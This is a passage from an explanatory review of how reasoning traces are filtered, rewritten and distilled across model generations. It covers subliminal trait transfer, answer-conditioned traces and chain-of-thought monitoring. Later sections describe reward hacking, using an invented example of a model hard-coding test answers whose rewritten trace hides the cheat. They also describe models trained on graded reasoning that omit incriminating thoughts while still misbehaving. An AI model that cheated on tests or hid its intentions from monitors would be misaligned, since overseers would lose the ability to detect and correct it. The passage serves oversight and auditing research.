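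At each stage, the team counted phrases that suggest backtracking, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

| Source of traces | With backtracking (%) | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Correct products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100 | 11.9 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3 training corpus | 10.6 | 0.23 | – |
| Student after distillation | 12.6 | 0.27 | 31.0 |
| After training on its own correct traces | 13.6 | 0.32 | 38.9 |
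| After preference training | 14.6 | 0.33 | 42.8 |

One round of distillation almost eliminated a habit that had appeared in every trace. Afterwards, backtracking was about as frequent in the student's output as in its training corpus, and two stages of self-training barely changed this. A developer can therefore strongly influence visible style by choosing the corpus, and the effect can last through further training.

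The phrase count measures style rather than readability, because a trace full of "wait" can be clear and a confusing trace may contain none of the listed phrases. Aneesh and colleagues have not checked the count against human labels, and they trained each version only once. The three student rows are successive stages of one model, so only two of them involve self-training. The rise from 12.6% to 14.6% is too small, and the sequence too short, to establish a trend.

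Repeated training can reduce a formatting fault at one stage and increase it at the next. The student gave an answer without closing its reasoning block in 16.4% of responses after distillation, 10.5% after training on its own correct traces, and 18.5% after preference training.

A model's behavior can also change in other ways while its style stays stable. Telling the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after distillation and by 9.2 points after the final stage. Counting backtracking phrases would not have revealed this growing sensitivity to pushback.

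Students also carry a teacher's phrasing over to new problems. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined sentences that distilled models wrote on mathematics and science tests. They compared each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled model. On average, more than 70% of the sentences were either much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, or similarly probable under both but made more or less probable by distillation, usually more. One of the distilled models was the 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's corpus.

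Imitation can introduce new faults. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' traces with the time people took to solve the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its six distilled students, and 0.53 for comparable models that had not learned from R1's traces. The students wrote long traces as R1 did, but were worse at matching length to difficulty. A filter that checks each trace for odd language would not detect this.

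### Experiments over several generations

The longest relevant chain of model generations suggests that some traits fade even when filters miss them. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to favor owls. They then trained each new generation from the same base model, using only filtered number sequences from the generation before. The first models mentioned owls in every response to a set of questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth.

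After the first step, the rate therefore fell by about 10% per generation in relative terms. If students lost undetectable language drift at the same pace, the 2% fault in the earlier example would affect about 12% of traces after ten rounds, instead of 18%, and would eventually level off at about 17%. But the owl trait was passed on through text that contained no words. Odd phrasing appears in the traces themselves, and fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce it, so it may fade much more slowly.

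Vo and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning between generations, so nothing replenished the trait. They also chose two of their three chains because the starting models produced plenty of usable data. They describe a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues, who restarted from the base model at each round but passed on ordinary text that expressed the trait. The seven traits tested usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse.

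Other studies repeat self-training but measure accuracy or variety. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) retrained code models on their own output for five rounds. Scores on a set of Python problems declined under every filtering strategy it compared. With no filter, all four models scored close to zero on a harder benchmark by the fifth round. These results suggest that filtering does not always prevent repeated training from making models less accurate, but they do not show whether the code or its explanations became harder to read.

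The choice of filter can make a large difference. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes how a solution with two errors that cancel out can pass an answer check. The model then learns the bad arithmetic, and the problem compounds over rounds. The paper also tracks Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's outputs become more alike. It rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without checks, but was only 0.35 in the fifth round when a program checked the reasoning. These checks took about ten minutes of processor time per round. In early rounds, they could reject too much because the model produced few correct solutions.

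An older line of work comes closest to the full cycle of drift and imitation. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) alternated task training with imitation in small models that communicated with one another. They copied a student to make a teacher, trained the teacher on the task, and had it generate examples. They then trained the original student on those examples for a limited number of steps and copied it to make the next teacher.

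In one experiment, a sender described an object with five properties, and a receiver had to reconstruct it. Each value of each property had one correct word, so the researchers could measure drift exactly. Both models started with scores of about 65% for task completion and correct word use. Ordinary task training raised both scores, but the task score ended up higher, so the receiver could interpret some words that the sender used incorrectly. Alternating between task training and imitation raised both scores more than task training alone.

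Lu and colleagues attribute the benefit to limiting how long the student imitates the teacher. In a short time, a student picks up regular patterns more easily than inconsistent ones, so it tends to keep the structure of ordinary language and miss some of the teacher's oddities. The same might happen when a reasoning model trains briefly on a teacher's traces. But a regular oddity, such as always using "marinade" to mean "simplify", would be easy to learn, so the student could still pick it up.

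The method did not remove all drift. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that the resulting models gave too little probability to human text, which is very close to what Sullivan and Koller's definition measures. The follow-up therefore combines the imitation cycle with continued training on human examples, which pull every generation back towards the same reference point.

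Developers of reasoning models could try the same remedy, but they would need suitable human text, and detailed human reasoning is scarce. When Du, Kisačanin and colleagues tested 50 human-written traces, a model learned far less from them than from the same number of machine-written ones.

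## What a filtered corpus can hide

A filtered corpus contains only the traces that passed the filter. Even a careful reader can't see some of the faults in those traces, and filtering or rewriting can remove evidence of how the teacher behaved. Faults that a filter can't detect may build up over successive models.

### Preferences in unrelated text

A model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Nature* in 2026 and call it subliminal learning. This is how the preference for owls in the previous section could pass from model to model through lists of numbers.

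*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a favorite animal or a tendency to misbehave, by fine-tuning it or adding an instruction to its prompt. The teacher then writes number sequences, code or reasoning traces for unrelated tasks, and a filter removes even subtle references to the trait. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining text, starting from the same model as the teacher, and compare it with a control student that learned from a model without the trait.

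In the replication, each student learned from 10,000 filtered number sequences. The largest effects appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. When the teacher's prompt favored Donald Trump, the student mentioned him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. For another trait, liking pandas, the team trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a developer looking for odd patterns in the numbers would probably have found none.

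The effect was far from universal. Ministral-8B showed almost no transfer, and chess moves transmitted traits less well than numbers. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new tasks, but the transfer was just as uneven. When the task was to summarise text, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

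Transfer also takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) explains that sampled text gives only a noisy indication of the teacher's probabilities. The noise averages out with more independent text, but not with more training on the same text. This data requirement gives little reassurance to a developer with a corpus like R1's, which had about 80 times as many examples as the replication used.

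The evidence is weaker for reasoning traces than for numbers. Cloud and colleagues tested reasoning traces, but van der Weijden and colleagues did not repeat that part. In the replication, every student also started from its teacher's base model. DeepSeek's restart was similar, because Dev2 and the model trained on its traces both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base. The restart discarded Dev2's weights, but the new model may still have been prone to picking up hidden traits from Dev2's text. The six distilled students began as Qwen and Llama models, so the replication is a poorer guide to what they could have inherited.

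Rewriting the traces may not remove hidden traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gisler and colleagues in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text that contradicted them. The filter may also introduce hidden traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers transmitted a trait only by choosing which existing examples to train on. An AI judge that selects traces could conceivably pass on its own preferences this way.

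Other findings are more encouraging. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* also cites two studies that found the effect brittle, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the student's performance on the task. The traits were all animal preferences that the researchers had planted themselves, so it is harder to say how well the method would work on a trait that arose by accident during reinforcement learning.

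### Correct traces written backwards from the answer

Earlier sections described students that learned well from traces with wrong answers. Correct traces can also make a student worse.

The problem arises when developers show a model the correct answer to a training question it couldn't solve and ask for reasoning that leads there. This practice is common, and STaR, the 2022 method from the first section, used it. The resulting trace ends in the right answer, so it passes a correctness filter.

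Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the harm of fine-tuning on traces written by a model that had been shown the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts, one with only the problem and one that also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The team kept correct traces from both prompts for the same 935 problems and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. They ran a similar experiment with programming problems, where a correct solution had to pass its tests.

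| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer (%) | Trained on traces written with the answer (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+, programming | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its ordinary traces therefore barely changed the score, while training on the other set lowered it sharply.

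For the pens problem, a trace written by a model that already knew the answer might read, "The answer should be 79. Seven boxes of 12 make 84, and taking away five gives 79, which matches." This invented trace is clear, correct at every step and entirely in English, so it would pass every filter in the earlier sections. But it starts from the answer, which a student won't have when it faces a new problem.

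Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern by checking whether a trace stated the final answer in its first fifth. This happened in 47.4% of the traces written with access to the answer and 26.6% of the others. Students trained on the traces written with access to the answer also stated answers earlier on new problems. They wrote longer traces than the control students, although they had learned from shorter ones. On MATH-500, they ran out of space without giving an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the control students.

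Two follow-up experiments narrowed down the cause. In the first, a student trained only on the traces that stated the answer early scored 64.2%, while one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Deleting the line where the answer first appeared in each early-answer trace, about 1.4% of the text, and retraining raised the lower score to 88.8%. In the second, the team still showed the model the answer but instructed it to derive the result before stating it. This cut the loss on MATH-500 from 16.2 points to 4.3, and more neutral instructions cut it to about one point. Most of the harm came from asking the model to reason towards the answer rather than from showing it the answer.

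The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Across eight models, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points, though the team trained most of them only once. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science did not clearly fall.

DeepSeek does not describe showing Dev2 the answers before it wrote its traces, so there is no reason to think the R1 corpus has this fault. It is less clear whether the cold-start data does, because a person or model rewriting a finished trace can see how it ends and may unintentionally put the conclusion earlier. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues had the same problem with their volunteers, who tended to state conclusions before the steps that led to them. Lee and colleagues did not test rewriting, so this risk is only an inference from their results.

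Some rewriting prompts would make the fault very hard to find afterwards. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) prints one for questions that come with supporting documents. When a student's draft is wrong, the prompt gives a teacher the correct answer and asks for repaired reasoning. The teacher must use only the documents and not invent facts, which is sensible, but must also not mention the supplied answer, the draft or the instructions. That ban may well prevent the early statement that caused most of the harm in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. But anyone who later reads the corpus will find what looks like an ordinary derivation, with no sign that the writer knew the answer in advance.

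Distillation can also introduce wrong reasoning steps while answers stay correct. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's reasoning on medical questions before and after distillation. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of the original model's classifiable steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% of the distilled model's. The average increase per question was 12.1 percentage points. If developers used the distilled model as the next teacher, a filter that checked only answers would accept all of these traces.

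Developers can easily avoid the fault that Lee and colleagues describe by leaving the answer out of the prompt. They can also screen a teacher before training a student model on its traces, by measuring how much more often the teacher states the answer early when the prompt includes it. Across the eight models, that difference had a correlation of 0.96 with the later loss. The team used it to predict a loss of 17.4 points for a model from a family it had not yet tested, and the actual loss was 17.6. The screen would be much less useful with a prompt that tells the teacher not to reveal the answer early.

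### Hard problems that drop out

A filter can also distort a corpus by removing hard problems more often than easy ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher has written one correct trace for each of 100 problems, 80 easy and 20 hard. Suppose also that 5% of the traces for easy problems and 40% of those for hard problems are unreadable.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
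| Correct traces | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Unreadable traces removed | 4 | 8 | – |
| Traces in the corpus | 76 | 12 | 13.6% |

The filter rejects only 12% of the traces but 40% of the hard ones. A reader of the finished corpus would see 88 clear, correct solutions and no sign that eight hard problems were missing. DeepSeek's published statistics would not reveal such a loss, because they break down the R1 corpus by subject and give average lengths but do not include difficulty.

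Unreadable traces are probably more common on hard problems, since R1 mixed languages more on harder puzzles. But the figures of 5% and 40% are invented, and no developer appears to have published real ones.

Whether sampling more traces keeps hard problems in the corpus depends on why their traces are unreadable. Suppose the developer collects four correct traces for each problem and keeps one readable trace if there is any. If each trace for a hard problem has an independent 40% chance of being unreadable, all four will be unreadable only 2.6% of the time, and hard problems will make up 19.6% of the corpus. But if the teacher can solve eight of the hard problems only in unreadable language, extra samples won't recover them. Nearly all the easy problems will still have a readable trace, so hard problems will make up about 13.0% of the corpus, slightly less than with one trace per problem.

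A developer could restore the original balance by discarding easy problems. For the 12 remaining hard problems to make up 20% of the corpus, only 48 easy ones could stay, so the corpus would shrink from 88 traces to 60. This also wouldn't recover the eight missing problems, which may be the ones that require methods the student hasn't learned.

Showing the teacher the answers to those problems and asking for clean solutions could make the student less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the model saw the answer only when it had failed to solve the problem. The student's accuracy fell by 4.0 points, even though every trace produced this way was correct. Carefully rewriting the teacher's own solution seems safer, provided that the rewrite keeps the order in which the teacher worked.

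### Warning signs that rewriting removes

Even a good rewrite has a drawback, because people also read traces to find out whether a model is misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that traces may reveal what training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using GPT-4o to look for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) in a more advanced model as it trained on programming problems. GPT-4o caught far more of it when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and output.

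Suppose a model is asked to write a sorting program, and its trace includes the remark, "The tests only use three lists, so I'll just return those three answers." The program passes the tests, so a correctness filter keeps it. A second model then rewrites the trace in a clearer style and produces, "I'll use a lookup table to handle the inputs efficiently." The corpus now contains the same cheating program with an innocent explanation. A monitor could have caught the original remark, but a student trained on the rewrite may learn to cheat without revealing it in its trace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses almost the same contrast to explain monitorability, noting that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

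This example is invented, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek's rewriting removed anything like this. But the published instructions would not have prevented it, because they required only the short solution after each trace to be faithful to the original. People checked the rewrites, but the paper does not mention checking whether the rewriting had removed signs of misconduct.

*DeepSeek-R1* warns that the first-person style may win unwarranted trust. It adds that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect choices by DeepSeek's engineers and are not evidence that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. The same caution applies to anyone auditing the training data, because an editor may have added the pauses, doubts and checks that make a trace look like a candid record.

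A student trained on rewritten traces still writes its own trace for each new problem and bases its answer at least partly on that text, so its reasoning isn't fake and a monitor can still learn something from it. But the developer loses evidence about the teacher and about which of the teacher's methods went into the corpus. Rejecting odd traces, as DeepSeek did for the larger corpus, avoids attributing text to the teacher that it didn't write, but discards the evidence altogether. Some of the rejected traces may be the ones an investigator would most want to read.

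### Filtering compared with rewarding the trace

If developers reward traces for looking acceptable, a model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Filtering for acceptable-looking traces applies some of the same pressure, but one round has a limited effect, and the limit is easy to calculate.

Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the teacher writes trace $z$, and suppose a filter keeps a fraction $k$ of the traces. The probability of each accepted trace rises to $q(z)=\pi(z)/k$, and that of each rejected trace falls to zero. The KL divergence between the filtered and original distributions is then

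$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{\pi(z)}=\ln\frac{1}{k}.$$

A filter that keeps 88% of traces, as in the example with hard problems, shifts the distribution by 0.13. Keeping half shifts it by 0.69, and keeping a tenth shifts it by 2.3. If a filter keeps a fraction $k$ of traces, no trace can become more than $1/k$ times as common as before, and the filter can't create a kind of trace that the teacher never wrote.

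The Qwen Team's rule against guesswork is an example. Suppose that out of 1,000 correct traces, 900 contain real working, 90 are obvious guesses, and 10 are guesses with plausible working made up around them. The filter removes the obvious guesses and misses the disguised ones, whose share of the traces rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. But every guess left in the corpus is now disguised, so a reader could easily conclude that the teacher never guesses.

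A reward can push much harder, because the model keeps producing new traces in response to it. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. The best possible model then satisfies

$$\pi^*(z)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

If disguised guesses earn one point more than obvious ones and $\beta$ is 0.1, their odds relative to obvious guesses rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at the theoretical optimum. DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so its penalty would have done little to limit this shift over a long run. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it can shift the odds far more than a single filter does.

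Filtering in every generation narrows the difference. If each round keeps half of the traces and students copy their corpora exactly, ten rounds could make a trace at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common. A filter approaches this limit only if the traces it rejects keep reappearing between rounds.

Evidence on the effects of rewarding a model's reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) says the company had previously shown that rewarding well-behaved reasoning can lead a model to omit incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI therefore had a policy against grading traces directly, but it discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder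 to measure. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has accidentally graded reasoning traces. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while it trained Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models. These cases suggest that limited, accidental grading can happen without obvious damage, but they provide little evidence about deliberate grading over a whole training run.

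DeepSeek deliberately graded R1's traces. Its language reward depended on the words in the trace, and its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the final summary. DeepSeek trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. It used its reward models only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. The language reward does little to encourage hiding a plan, since a harmful plan in good English scores as well as a harmless one. The safety reward is riskier, because a model could raise its score by leaving a harmful plan out of the trace. DeepSeek does not report testing for this.

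In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. As The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow this recommendation and still filter traces by their content before distilling them.

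Models may also be worse at disguising their reasoning than this discussion implies. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, from March 2026, describes tests in which models had to follow instructions about the trace itself, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of long traces, and DeepSeek-R1 in 0.1% of its tests. Reinforcement learning on correct answers made models much worse at following such instructions. These results are reassuring about models that deliberately try to hide their thoughts, but less so about selection, because training can make candid traces rarer even if the model could not have suppressed them when asked.

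### Records that would help

Developers could detect many of these problems if they kept better records. The table separates measures that researchers have tried from those that are still proposals for reasoning corpora.

| What the corpus may hide | Possible measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited preferences | Compare the student with a control student trained on another model's text | Used in experiments; a proposal for commercial corpora |
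| Reasoning towards a known answer | Leave the answer out of the prompt, or ask for the derivation first | Tested by Lee and colleagues |
| Missing hard problems | Publish rejection rates for each level of difficulty | Proposal |
| Lost warning signs | Keep rejected traces and the originals of rewritten ones | Proposal; OpenAI recommends something similar for agents |
| Pressure to conceal | Stop graders from seeing the reasoning | OpenAI guideline for reinforcement learning |

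Keeping the rejected traces would be the most helpful step, because a developer could then calculate rejection rates by difficulty, check whether odd traces contained signs of misconduct, and apply a better filter later. Storage should not be an obstacle. The R1 corpus had about 4.3 billion tokens, or 17 gigabytes at roughly four bytes each, and ten times as much rejected text would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

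OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, for example in write-once storage, to make incidents easier to investigate. The same protection would suit the originals of rewritten traces, because an investigator has to know that the supposed original has not itself been edited.

Each trace should also carry a short history that includes which model wrote it, whether that model had seen the answer, who or what rewrote the trace, and which filters it passed. No one can recover this information from the text of a good rewrite, but a developer can record it automatically when the trace is made. This is also a proposal, and it would work only if the history stayed with the trace when other developers reused the data.

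People would not have to read the whole archive. If 1% of the rejected traces contain some warning sign, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such trace. The readers would still have to recognise the warning sign, which is hard when the trace is written in strange language. An AI model could help interpret the text, though a developer should save its interpretation separately and leave the original unchanged.

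Outside auditors may get some access to such material. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which one of them, Apollo Research, will receive relevant training data and records of interventions in training. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of an earlier promise of employee-level access. The quoted terms do not specify whether relevant training data includes the traces that a filter rejected.
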